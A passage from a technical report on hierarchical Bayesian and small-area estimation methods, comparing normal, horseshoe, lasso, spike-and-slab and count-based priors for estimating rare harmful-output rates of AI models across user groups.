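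The same study examined speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. Black men had the highest word error rates and white women the lowest, and the method pulled both groups' estimates towards the mean. The pull was stronger when the analysis counted speakers instead of recordings, because the groups were then much smaller. Pooling therefore understated the high error rate for Black men, which was the disparity that most needed reporting.

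### Results on AI benchmarks

The most extensive test of empirical Bayes on language models is by Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They estimated the accuracy of four small language models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, most divided by topic or task. They drew 1,000 small samples from each dataset, with only ten questions in some subgroups, and compared the estimates from each sample with the accuracy on the full dataset. The regression part of their empirical Bayes model used features such as the text of the questions and the language models' confidence.

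On average, empirical Bayes had a mean squared error 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression predictions alone. Its 95% intervals were 20% narrower than the direct ones, and on most datasets they contained the true value at least 90% of the time. When every subgroup had ten questions, its error was typically 19% lower than that of the direct estimates. With 50 questions, its error was still 14% lower, while that of the regression alone was 52% higher. However, on one set of text-generation tasks, where most subgroups were large, the direct estimates were more accurate than empirical Bayes.

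Like Stein's result, these figures describe the groups as a whole, not the few that may matter most. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals also guarantee coverage only on average, so the interval for a particular group may contain the true value much less often.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's fully Bayesian framework, which models the counts of successes directly and so avoids the normal approximation for y. The framework assumes that group differences are normally distributed on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so estimated rates can never fall below zero. By default, the software runs four MCMC chains and discards the first 2,000 draws of each. The analyst checks that the chains agree before using the results.

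In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, but the hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domain scores. Pooling barely changed the domain scores, as expected with so much data.

Luettgau and colleagues studied a case closer to the problem of repeated prompts, analysing 11,650 attempts by four models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. The models usually either passed a task every time or failed it every time. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task fitted the results better than one without. Harm evaluations may likewise need a separate rate for each prompt if some prompts nearly always elicit harm and most never do.

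Evaluators of rare harms should not copy the priors from these examples unchanged. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, describe HiBayES's priors as non-informative, but one of them is very informative for small groups. In the coding and reasoning example, that prior puts nearly all its probability on a standard deviation between domains of less than 0.3 in log-odds. Harm rates of 0.5% and 4% differ by 2.1 in log-odds. With a common rate of 0.5% and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3, a group with three harmful outputs in 80 would have a pooled estimate of only about 0.5% to 0.7%. The prior mattered little in the original example because each domain had over a thousand results. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, which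 would reveal this problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical Bayesian models with simple confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of related items. The simple intervals and the item bootstrap ignored the structure of the data and gave biased estimates, which could make two models seem to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On a benchmark of agentic tasks, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This stability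 is weak evidence of accuracy, because strong shrinkage makes estimates stable even when it pulls them towards the wrong value.

Safety data have had less attention. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray, 2026) applies a hierarchical model to tests of how well language models withstand attacks. The model groups similar prompts so that they are not counted as independent evidence, and it reduced mean absolute error by 4% to 73%. This supports pooling on safety benchmarks, but it does not test whether pooling preserves an exceptional user group's result, because the clusters consist of prompts, not users.

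### The same fraction for every group

When all groups have the same V, the standard hierarchical model shrinks each by the same fraction, however extreme its result. The table compares this with the two-rate prior, which allows for a few exceptional groups.

| Harmful outputs in 80 | Direct estimate | Standard model (A = V/4) | Distance removed | Two-rate prior | Distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
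| 1 | 1.25% | 0.65% | 80% | 0.5% | 94% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 80% | 0.8% | 84% |
| 3 | 3.75% | 1.15% | 80% | 2.1% | 51% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.4% | 80% | 3.6% | 32% |

A group with 20 harmful outputs, a quarter of those graded, would have a pooled estimate of only 5.4%. Such a result would be very unlikely at the common rate, but the standard model shrinks it toward the mean by the same proportion as it would a single harmful output. The weight depends only on A and V, so the distance between y and m affects it only through that group's small contribution to the estimate of A.

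With equal V and no covariates, pooling shrinks every group equally, so it also leaves their order unchanged. If the evaluator flags every group with a pooled estimate above 1%, the flagged groups will be those with three or more harmful outputs, the same groups that a cut-off on the raw counts would flag. Pooling therefore does not change the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures in this case. It can improve that trade-off when groups have different amounts of data, or when covariates or other sources add information.

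The intervals can mislead in the same way. In the invented case with five failing groups, the fitted weight of 0.29 gives those groups an average estimated rate of 1.6%, when their true rate is 4%. Each failing group's 95% interval has under a 2% chance of containing the true rate. The method will still seem slightly cautious overall, because about 97% of the intervals across all 200 groups will contain the true rate.

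Pooled estimates also make groups look more alike than they are. *Correcting the bias in the range of a statistic across small areas* reviews results showing that direct estimates can greatly exaggerate the spread between areas, while Bayes and empirical Bayes estimates can greatly understate it. In our example with A = V/4, the standard deviation is 0.39 points for the true rates, 0.88 for the direct estimates and 0.18 for the pooled estimates, so a chart of the pooled estimates would show less than half of the real spread between groups.

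"Constrained Bayes" methods correct this by stretching the pooled estimates until their spread matches the estimated true spread. Here the weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.45, and the estimate for the group with three harmful outputs would move from 1.15% to 1.95%. The estimates become less accurate on average but show the differences between groups more realistically. Every group still gets the same weight, so the method does not treat exceptional groups differently.

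### Poor coverage in school test scores

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* tests how badly the intervals can fail when groups differ. The US national school assessment does not publish an average for any group with fewer than 62 sampled students, so many results for minority students go unpublished. The 2026 study simulated eighth-grade mathematics scores and estimated averages for racial groups within states, many of them below that threshold. It ran 100 simulations with ten states that resembled the national pattern and 100 with ten that did not.

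Like the Fay–Herriot model, the standard model in this study has a single variance for differences between states, but it works with individual scores. It assumes that characteristics such as race have the same effect on scores in every state. The adaptive model lets these effects vary and gives each one its own variance between states, so it pools more strongly for effects that are similar across states.

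| States | Model | 95% intervals containing the truth | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Standard | 72% | 5.2 |
| Similar | Adaptive | 93% | 10.8 |
| Dissimilar | Standard | 50% | 7.5 |
| Dissimilar | Adaptive | 93% | 10.7 |

The adaptive model had much better intervals than the standard model but larger average errors. Most of the extra error came from groups with about three sampled students or fewer. For these groups in dissimilar states, the adaptive model's average error was 22.3 points, against 8.5 for the standard model. The standard model had an advantage in these tiny groups because their true averages in the simulation were close to the overall one. In dissimilar states, the adaptive model was more accurate for groups with more than 30 students, with an error of 5.2 points against 6.4.

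The case of Asian students in Alaska is the closest analogue to a real failure that pooling hides. Each simulation sampled about 26 of them. The standard model's intervals contained their true average only 2% of the time, and its estimates were off by 18.6 points on average. The adaptive model's intervals contained the true average 95% of the time, and its estimates were off by 6.8 points on average.

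This is good evidence against assuming that every effect is the same everywhere, but it is not much evidence about the shape of the prior. In a second test, on international scores from 78 countries, the study added a conventional hierarchical model whose effects could also vary by country. Its intervals agreed with the direct survey estimates almost exactly as often as the adaptive model's. An evaluator should therefore try letting covariate effects vary before attributing poor coverage to the normal distribution. Even the adaptive model uses the same variance for an effect in all countries, so unlike a heavy-tailed prior, it makes no separate allowance for a single exceptional country.

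## Choosing between the horseshoe and the lasso prior

Global-local priors replace the standard model's single variance, A, with a separate variance for each group. The estimate for a group with an exceptional result can then stay close to that group's data, while the estimates for most other groups shrink almost all the way to the common rate.

### A separate variance for each group

The equations for y and θ stay the same, but the variance of the group effect u changes from A to τ²λ². The global scale, τ, has one value for all groups and sets the overall strength of pooling. The local scale, λ, has a different value for each group. With the new variance, the shrinkage coefficient becomes

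κ = V/(V + τ²λ²)

A group with a κ of 1 gets the predicted rate, and a group with a κ of 0 keeps its direct estimate. The standard model is the special case in which λ equals 1 for every group. Otherwise λ is unknown, so the pooled estimate uses the posterior average of κ:

pooled estimate = m + (1 − average κ) × (y − m)

The average κ depends on the group's own result, y. A value of y far from m is much more probable if λ is large, so it lowers the average κ and the model shrinks the estimate less.

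The horseshoe and the lasso differ only in their prior for λ:

- Horseshoe: λ has the density 2/[π(1 + λ²)] for λ above 0, which is the half-Cauchy distribution.
- Lasso: λ² has the density exp(−λ²), which is the exponential distribution.

The median λ is similar under the two priors, at 1 for the horseshoe and 0.83 for the lasso. But the probability that λ exceeds 10 is 6% under the horseshoe and e⁻¹⁰⁰, or practically zero, under the lasso.

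### How the horseshoe got its name

The difference is easier to see in the prior for κ. With τ = 1 and V = 1, κ is 1/(1 + λ²), so λ = √((1 − κ)/κ). To convert a density for λ into one for κ, we multiply it by the absolute rate at which λ changes with κ, which is 1/[2κ√(κ(1 − κ))]. Since 1 + λ² equals 1/κ, the half-Cauchy density is 2κ/π. The product is

p(κ) = 1/[π√(κ(1 − κ))]

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density is lowest at κ = 1/2 and rises without limit towards 0 and 1, forming the U shape that gives the horseshoe its name. About 20% of the probability lies below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, with only 13% between 0.4 and 0.6. Before any results come in, a group is therefore more likely to need almost no pooling or almost complete pooling than something in between. The group's result then shifts the probability towards one end or the other.

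The same steps give the lasso a density for κ of exp(−(1 − κ)/κ)/κ². This peaks at κ = 1/2, where the horseshoe's density is lowest, and falls to zero at κ = 0. The probability of a κ below 0.1 is 0.01%, so the lasso prior nearly rules out leaving a group unshrunk.

A smaller τ moves both distributions towards complete pooling. At τ = 0.1, the horseshoe puts 81% of its probability above 0.9 but still keeps 2% below 0.1. This matches the invented case fairly well, since five of its 200 groups are failing.

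### Pooled estimates under each prior

The next table uses the standard error as its unit, so V = 1. The residual r is y − m, and τ is 0.5, which matches the earlier example where A was V/4. Each entry is the pooled estimate's distance from m.

| Residual | Normal | Lasso | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 3.35 |
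| 6 | 1.20 | 3.17 | 5.64 |

A residual of 1 is probably noise, and all three priors remove at least three quarters of it. The horseshoe keeps 84% of a residual of 4, while the lasso keeps 34% and the normal prior 20%.

The gap is wider when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, the horseshoe shrinks a residual of 1 to 0.07 and a residual of 4 to about 3.1. The lasso and the normal prior both shrink a residual of 4 to about 0.04. The lasso can therefore protect an exceptional group from heavy shrinkage only if τ is fairly large, and a large τ weakens pooling for the other groups.

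In the invented example, a group with three harmful outputs in 80 has a residual of 4.1 standard errors. At τ = 0.5, its pooled estimate is 1.15% under the normal prior, 1.6% under the lasso and 3.3% under the horseshoe. The two-rate prior, which used the exact probabilities of the counts, gave 2.1%. The horseshoe estimate is probably too high because all three models assume normally distributed errors. Under that assumption, chance would produce a residual this large in about one in 50,000 groups, but the actual frequency is about one in 130. This approximation matters more with the horseshoe because the other two priors shrink the estimate more anyway.

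### Large residuals and the tails of the prior

A result known as Tweedie's formula explains the differences in the table. If f(r) is the density of residuals that the model predicts, then

pooled estimate = y + V × (slope of log f at r)

For a group above m, the second term is negative, so it lowers the group's estimate. The size of the reduction depends on how fast f falls as residuals grow.

Under the normal prior, f is a normal curve with variance τ² + V. The slope of its logarithm is −r/(τ² + V), so the cut is a fixed proportion of the residual (80% in the table). Under the lasso prior, the group effect follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially. For large r the slope approaches −√2/τ, so the cut levels off at √2V/τ, which is 2.83 standard errors in the table. Under the horseshoe, f falls roughly as 1/r², so the slope of its logarithm is about −2/r and the cut is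 about 2V/r, which shrinks as the residual grows. At a residual of 6 this approximation gives 0.33, close to the exact cut of 0.36.

The standard model reduced the estimate for the group with 20 harmful outputs in 80 from 25% to 5.4%. The lasso with the same τ gives 22.8%, and the horseshoe gives 24.9%. An evaluator would notice a failure this severe with either prior, so the choice between them matters most for groups two to five standard errors above the common rate.

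Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, prove the 2V/r result for areas with unequal sampling variances. A similar result holds for other priors whose tails fall as a power of r, so it does not depend on the exact half-Cauchy form. The theorem limits how much the prior shrinks a direct estimate, not how far a corrupted one can move the final estimate, so it does not support their argument that the result limits the damage from one corrupted direct estimate. With a single source, the horseshoe preserves a faulty measurement as well as it preserves a real failure. If a broken grader reports 30% harm for one group, the horseshoe estimate will be close to 30%, while the normal prior would remove a fixed share of the error.

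The lasso prior also differs from the lasso penalty used in the structured regression study mentioned earlier. The penalty gives the most probable value under a Laplace prior, while the pooled estimates here are posterior means. With the settings in the table, the penalty would set any residual below 2.83 to exactly zero and reduce a residual of 4 to 1.17. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) reviews theoretical work showing that the penalty's good properties do not carry over to the full posterior. One paper it cites calls that posterior "useless for uncertainty quantification" when most effects are zero. The penalty's good properties are therefore not a reason to trust credible intervals from the lasso prior.

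### Simulations with few and many exceptions

Bhadra and Polson compared the horseshoe with two normal models on 49 simulated areas laid out in a square grid. The first was the Fay–Herriot model. The second also pooled each area towards its neighbours. They varied the sampling variance tenfold between areas and ran 100 simulations for each of three patterns of true differences:

- Few exceptions: six areas had effects of 3.5 to 5, and the rest followed the regression exactly.
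- Smooth differences: neighbouring areas had similar effects.
- Dense differences: every area had its own moderate effect, drawn from one normal distribution.

The table gives each method's mean squared error as a share of the direct estimator's, followed by the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

| True differences | Fay–Herriot | Normal with neighbours | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
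| Few exceptions | 66% (93%) | 69% (93%) | 42% (97%) |
| Smooth | 31% (94%) | 28% (88%) | 35% (87%) |
| Dense | 38% (94%) | 40% (90%) | 43% (88%) |

When only a few areas were exceptional, the horseshoe also had the shortest intervals, averaging 2.24 in length against 2.93 for the Fay–Herriot model. In the other two patterns, the horseshoe had the largest error of the three models, and its intervals were too narrow. The coverage figures are averages over all 49 areas, so they do not show how often the intervals for the six exceptional areas contained the true value.

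A second experiment kept six exceptional areas and varied the size of their effects from 1 to 6. The methods performed about equally when the effects were 1. As the effects grew, the Fay–Herriot model's mean squared error rose steadily from 0.13 to 0.78. The horseshoe's error peaked at about 0.50 for effects of 4 and fell to 0.32 for effects of 6. Effects of intermediate size are hardest for the horseshoe because noise could plausibly explain them. Effects of 6 are clear enough that the horseshoe barely shrinks them.

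Lip cancer rates in 56 Scottish districts vary smoothly across the map, and models that ignored this predicted them less well. When Bhadra and Polson predicted each district from the others, the neighbour model had an error of 0.42, the Fay–Herriot model 0.67 and the horseshoe 0.83, slightly worse than the 0.81 from predicting the overall mean. The horseshoe still kept its estimates for the five most unusual districts close to their data, with κ at or below 0.15. User groups can also have neighbours, such as related languages or adjacent age bands. If harm rates vary smoothly between these neighbours, the evaluator should include those relationships in the regression before relying on a heavy-tailed prior.

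These experiments did not include the lasso. In 2018, Tang, Ghosh and colleagues considered both priors and reported that global-local priors improved the estimates in most cases. Cahoy and Sedransk quote that study's conclusion that lasso priors cause more shrinkage than horseshoe priors, and their own Florida results with two sources show the same. They also quote a warning from another study that the lasso may shrink large effects too much and small ones too little. Small effects can be shrunk too little because, when the model estimates τ from data with a few large exceptions, the lasso needs a larger τ to accommodate them, which reduces pooling for every ordinary group. The earlier table does not show this effect because it holds τ fixed, and there the lasso shrinks a residual of 1 slightly more than the horseshoe does.

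In *A hierarchical gamma prior for modeling random effects in small area estimation*, Tang and Zhang (2024) compared the horseshoe, the lasso and the Fay–Herriot model. They simulated 100, 500 and 1,000 areas and gave a real effect to 20%, 50% or 80% of them, keeping the overall spread the same. With effects in 20% of areas, the horseshoe had the smallest errors. With effects in 80%, the lasso did best and the horseshoe worst. The horseshoe was also worst when all effects came from one normal distribution. In both settings where it did worst, its intervals contained the true values much less often than they should.

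Results on real poverty data are mixed. Tang and Zhang compared survey-based estimates of child poverty in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, with census figures. The mean squared error was 2.55 for the Fay–Herriot model, 2.04 for the horseshoe and 1.68 for the lasso. Despite having the lowest error, the lasso had the worst deviance information criterion (DIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. For 3,141 counties, where they had no census figures for comparison, the lasso had a much better DIC than the horseshoe, which also did worse than the Fay–Herriot model. This is likely because many counties differ moderately from the regression's predictions, rather than a few differing greatly.

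The evidence therefore favours the horseshoe only when exceptions are few. Whether harm rates have few exceptions depends on what causes the harm. A broken safety filter in one regional version would affect a few groups severely, while weak training data in dozens of languages could produce many moderate differences.

### Estimating the global scale

An evaluator rarely knows in advance how many groups are exceptional, so the model has to estimate τ from all the groups together. For each possible τ, it multiplies the predicted densities of all observed residuals. Empirical Bayes picks the τ with the highest product, while a fully Bayesian analysis gives τ its own prior, usually another half-Cauchy.

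If most residuals are no larger than sampling error would produce, a small τ fits them best. Under the horseshoe, a few large residuals do little to change this, because a large λ can account for each one. Bhadra and Polson show that when q of the N groups are exceptional, the ideal τ is on the order of (q/N) × √log(N/q) standard errors. For five exceptional groups out of 200, this is about 0.05 standard errors.

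The drawback of such a small τ is that it shrinks moderate residuals almost to zero. At τ = 0.05, the horseshoe reduces a residual of 4 to about 2.9, but it reduces a residual of 2 to 0.14. In the invented example, a direct estimate of 2.1% would become about 0.6%, so a group with four times the common harm rate could look ordinary. Only more test outputs would reveal the difference, because they lower V and so increase the residual measured in standard errors.

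Empirical Bayes can also estimate τ as zero. If no group stands out, the product of densities may keep rising as τ falls. When τ is zero, κ is 1 for every group. The standard model has the same fault when its estimate of A is zero.

Bhadra and Polson keep τ from collapsing to zero by restricting it to between 1/N and 1. With 200 groups the lower limit is 0.005, which shrinks a residual of 6 only to 5.6 but shrinks a residual of 4 to 1.4. They consider a half-Cauchy prior on τ safer when there are few areas, because averaging over τ never fixes it at zero.

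That prior needs a scale that matches the units of the residuals. The usual choice, a half-Cauchy with a median of 1, suits residuals measured in standard errors. If the evaluator enters harm rates as proportions, the same prior has a median of 100 percentage points, or about 127 standard errors in the invented example. Data from the 200 groups would largely outweigh it, but data from a dozen groups might not. The evaluator can avoid this problem by dividing the residuals by a typical standard error or multiplying the prior's scale by it.

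Strong exceptions can also cause the opposite error by raising τ and weakening the pooling of ordinary groups, though Bhadra and Polson regard this as a mild problem.

### Spike-and-slab priors

A spike-and-slab prior separates ordinary from exceptional groups explicitly. With probability 1 − p, a group's effect is exactly zero (the "spike"). With probability p, it comes from a normal distribution with variance A (the "slab"). The shrinkage coefficient is then

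κ = 1 − P × A/(A + V)

where P is the posterior probability that the group has an effect. P rises with the residual, so κ falls. For very large residuals P approaches 1, and the cut becomes a fixed proportion again, V/(A + V). This is small if the slab is wide. The prior for A must be a proper probability distribution, because if every effect is zero the data contain no information about the slab.

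Datta and Mandal (2015), in *Small Area Estimation With Uncertain Random Effects*, applied this prior to the same child poverty data. The rate for Massachusetts was about 3.8 standard errors from its predicted value. In a standard test, the differences that the regression did not explain were significant with Massachusetts included (p = 0.025) but not without it (p = 0.28). Under the Fay–Herriot model, this one state was enough to justify group effects for all 51 areas.

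The spike-and-slab model gave each state a 20% prior probability of an effect. After fitting the data, the probability was 83% for Massachusetts and below 30% for every other state. The posterior variances averaged 54% of those from the Fay–Herriot model, but the variance for Massachusetts was about 60% higher than under Fay–Herriot. The mean squared error against the census fell from 2.35 to 1.96, compared with 12.3 for the direct estimates.

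Even so, the spike-and-slab model's estimate for Massachusetts, the state where an exception mattered most, was more than two percentage points too low, as was the Fay–Herriot estimate. The spike-and-slab model missed only three other states by that much. A model can have lower average error and still estimate the main exception poorly, so an evaluator needs to check both.

In simulations with effects in 10% of areas, the Fay–Herriot model's mean squared error was 18% to 66% higher than the spike-and-slab model's, depending on effect size. With effects in 75% of areas, the spike-and-slab model no longer had an advantage, and the Fay–Herriot model did about 8% better for the smaller effects.

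The main attraction for safety work is P, since "an 83% chance of being exceptional" is easier to explain to readers than a κ. However, Tang and Zhang report that the 2018 study often found global-local priors more accurate. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues also point to the heavy computation in large regressions, where the number of possible combinations of zero and nonzero effects doubles with each added effect. This is less of a concern here because, with one effect per group, the sampler can update each group's probability separately once it has values for the shared parameters.

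### Priors that adjust their own tails

Tang and Zhang propose a hierarchical gamma prior to avoid choosing between the horseshoe and the lasso. Each group's variance follows a gamma distribution with density proportional to

s^(a − 1) × exp(−b × s)

where s is the variance, and the model estimates a and b from the data. When a is 1, this is the lasso prior. When a and b are both close to zero, the prior concentrates near zero but has a long tail, much like the horseshoe.

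In the simulations, this prior was not always the most accurate, but it was usually close to the best. The estimated a was well below 1 when 20% of areas had effects and close to 1 when 80% did. For the 3,141 counties, the median estimate of a was 0.97, which makes the prior almost identical to the lasso. This prior usually added no more than 15% to the computing time, much less than fitting and comparing several priors would add.

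This prior has two limitations for safety evaluation. First, with only 51 areas, the data provided little information about a, and values from 0.1 to 0.9 were about equally plausible. Tang and Zhang therefore recommend the prior for large numbers of areas. Second, the tail is exponential for any b above zero, so the cut for very large residuals approaches √(2b) × V instead of zero. This is harmless when b is tiny, but if many moderate differences push b up, a single severe failure will be cut by more.

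Nishina, Onizuka and Hashimoto (2026), in *Global-local shrinkage priors for modeling random effects*, tested a similar gamma prior against the horseshoe on two related outcomes per area, with neighbouring areas also correlated. The two priors did about equally well when half of the effects were large. The horseshoe was better when only a fifth were large, and the gamma prior was better when all effects were normally distributed. But the gamma prior's estimates and intervals got worse when the simulation set the smallest 50% or 80% of effects to exactly zero and left the rest at varied sizes, so it doesn't always give good results even though it can adapt. Nishina and colleagues suggest fitting both priors and comparing them.

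Their model also gives each outcome in each area its own λ. An earlier version had one λ per area, so when an area had both an exceptional outcome and an ordinary one, it pooled the exceptional one too much or the ordinary one too little. An evaluator who measures both self-harm advice and privacy leaks for each user group, for example, would face the same choice. With a separate λ for each harm in each group, a group can fail on one harm without reducing the pooling of its estimate for the other.

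*Tail-adaptive Bayesian shrinkage* (2020) introduces another adaptive prior, whose tails become heavier when there are more exceptions and lighter when there are fewer. The paper proposes it because existing global-local priors may perform poorly when exceptions are neither rare nor common.

### Which prior suits which evaluation

The horseshoe is the better choice when the evaluator expects at most about a fifth of groups to differ from the regression, and expects those differences to be large. It suits a search for isolated faults, such as a filter that fails in one language. Because the horseshoe shrinks extreme results very little, the evaluator should first check the grader and the sampling variances for any group with a low κ.

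The lasso is the better choice when most groups differ somewhat and the aim is to estimate all of them accurately, for example to compare quality across 100 languages. In that setting the horseshoe's intervals are too narrow, and it can shrink real but moderate differences nearly to zero. The lasso understates severe failures, so an evaluator who uses it should also report the direct estimates for the groups with the highest estimates.

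If the number of exceptions is unknown and there are several hundred groups, the hierarchical gamma prior is a reasonable alternative. With a few dozen groups, there is rarely enough data to determine the shape of the tail, so the evaluator should fit both the horseshoe and the lasso. The normal prior is best when group effects follow one normal distribution, but an evaluator who chooses it for that reason must already be confident that no group is failing badly, which is usually what the evaluation is meant to find out.

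For most safety evaluations, missing a severe failure is the worst mistake, which is a reason to use the horseshoe for the main analysis and the lasso as a check. If a group has a high estimate under the horseshoe and an ordinary one under the lasso, its estimate depends more on the prior than on the data, so the evaluator should collect more outputs for it.

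## Groups with no harmful outputs or very few

All the models compared so far assume that a group's direct estimate varies around its true rate with normal error. When harm is rare, this assumption makes chance results look exceptional, and the horseshoe then leaves them almost unshrunk, as happened with the group that had three harmful outputs.

### How the normal approximation fails

At a harm rate of 0.5%, a group with 80 outputs has 0.4 harmful ones on average. The count cannot fall below zero but can rise well above 0.4, so its distribution has a long right tail. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance is symmetric and gives that tail far too little probability.

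| Harmful outputs in 80 | Standard errors above 0.5% | Chance under the normal model | Exact binomial chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2.5 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 or more | 4.1 | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 130 |
| 4 or more | 5.7 | 1 in 170 million | 1 in 1,400 |

The usual continuity correction, which starts the tail at 2.5 harmful outputs instead of 3, only raises the normal model's probability of an ordinary group reaching three from 1 in 53,000 to 1 in 2,300. The model therefore treats the one or two ordinary groups in 200 that reach three by chance as almost certainly exceptional. Even with τ as small as 0.05 percentage points, the horseshoe estimates such a group's harmful-output rate at 3.1%.

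The usual formula gives a group with no harmful outputs a variance of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the same fault in language-model evaluations. They simulated small tests of systems whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The interval is much less reliable when harm is rare. With 80 outputs and a true harm rate of 0.5%, it contains the true rate only about 33% of the time, because it has zero width whenever no outputs are harmful.

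Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both would contain the 0.5% rate about 94% of the time here. Both work well for reporting a single group, but a uniform prior is a poor basis for pooling. It gives a group with no harmful outputs a posterior mean of 1/82, or 1.2%. Its estimates for 200 ordinary groups average 1.7%, more than three times the true rate.

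### Variances from a smoothed rate

The smallest fix keeps the normal model and calculates V from a rate that cannot be zero. Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026) use this approach in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, for a survey of wasting (low weight for height) among children in Zambia. The national rate was 4.2%, but 24 of the 115 districts had no usable variance, 10 because they contained a single sampled cluster of households and 14 because their clusters had identical rates. They add a "phantom" cluster to each of these districts, with the national urban or rural rate and an average survey weight, and then apply the ordinary variance formula. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) does the same with regional rates for 12 of 300 areas. It also mentions generalised variance functions, which predict each area's variance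 from its estimated rate and other characteristics.

For a simple sample of n outputs with k harmful ones, adding n₀ phantom outputs at a rate of p₀ gives

smoothed rate = (k + n₀p₀)/(n + n₀)

Suppose the evaluator adds 80 phantom outputs with a harmful rate of 0.5% to each group and computes the sampling variance as p(1 − p)/80, where p is the smoothed rate. A group with no harmful outputs has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points instead of zero. A group with three has a standard error of 1.6 points, which puts its direct estimate 2.0 standard errors above the common rate instead of 4.1. With the τ of 0.39 points used in the earlier comparison of priors, the horseshoe estimate for the group with three falls from 3.3% to 1.3%. The estimate for a group with 20 harmful outputs is still about 24%.

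This formula, like the usual one, still gives a group less weight the more harm the evaluator found. In the invented case with no failing groups, a precision-weighted average would so put the common rate at about 0.2% instead of 0.5%. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating the common rate from the total counts, but the model's error distribution will still be symmetric even though the real errors are skewed.

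### Modelling the counts directly

When data are too sparse for reliable direct estimates or variances, statisticians usually model the raw counts, as *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (2022) explains. The first equation of the Fay–Herriot model becomes

k ~ Binomial(n, θ)

where θ is the group's harm rate. The evaluator no longer needs V, and zero becomes an ordinary result with a known probability. If an automated grader produced the counts, the flag rate q takes the place of θ.

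At low rates, a Poisson distribution with mean nθ is almost identical to the binomial. In the invented case it gives three or more harmful outputs a chance of 0.79%, compared with the exact 0.77%. It also allows a solution by hand. The Poisson probability of k is proportional to θᵏ × exp(−nθ). A Gamma(a, b) prior has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−bθ) and a mean of a/b. Their product is proportional to

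θᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × exp(−(b + n)θ)

This is a Gamma(a + k, b + n) distribution, so

pooled estimate = (a + k)/(b + n)

The prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family. It has the same effect as having already observed b outputs, a of them harmful.

A Gamma(1, 200) prior has a mean of 0.5%. With this prior, three harmful outputs in 80 give a posterior mean of 4/280, or about 1.4%, with a 95% credible interval from 0.4% to 3.1%. Zero harmful outputs in 80 give a posterior mean of 1/280, or about 0.36%, with an interval from 0.01% to 1.3%. The second interval is much narrower than the one from a uniform prior, but it still leaves some uncertainty about the rate. The values 1 and 200 are realistic, because in the version of the invented case with five failing groups, a gamma prior with the same mean and variance as the true rates has a = 1.2 and b = 197.

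The conjugate model corrects the error distribution but, like the normal prior, moves every group's estimate the same fraction of the way toward the prior mean. That fraction is b/(b + n), or 71% here, so a group with 20 harmful outputs in 80 gets an estimate of 7.5%. For a group with three harmful outputs, the posterior probability of a rate above 4% is only 0.4%, whereas the two-rate prior gave a 45% chance that the rate was 4%.

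The Poisson model also assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Repeated outputs from one prompt push the variance above the mean, because a single bad prompt can add many harmful outputs at once. Kharabati, Amini and Arashi (2026), in *Variational Bayesian Sparse Negative Binomial Regression*, compared Poisson models with negative binomial models, which have an extra parameter for this excess variation. In their simulations with horseshoe and spike-and-slab priors, the Poisson models did much worse when there was excess variation, and the negative binomial models still worked well when there was none. They therefore consider the negative binomial the safer default.

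An evaluator needs counts for each prompt to use that extra parameter properly. With only one total per group, the evaluator cannot separate variation between prompts from real differences between groups. A rougher option is to divide both k and n by the design effect. If the 80 outputs came from four prompts run 20 times each, with the design effect of 5.90 found earlier, three harmful outputs in 80 count as about 0.5 in 14, and the estimate under the Gamma(1, 200) prior falls from 1.4% to 0.7%.

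Count models can also smooth too much. *Direct-Assisted Bayesian Unit-level Modeling for Small Area Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence* (2024) warns that these models' estimates for small areas may not add up to the direct estimate for the larger area containing them. It includes the larger area's direct estimate in the model to bring the two closer. A safety evaluator could compare the pooled estimates for all Portuguese-speaking groups, weighted by use, with the direct estimate for Portuguese speakers as a whole.

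### A horseshoe on the log-odds

To keep severe failures visible, the evaluator can combine the binomial distribution with a heavy-tailed prior. The usual way is to put the group effects on the log-odds scale:

log(θ/(1 − θ)) = m + u

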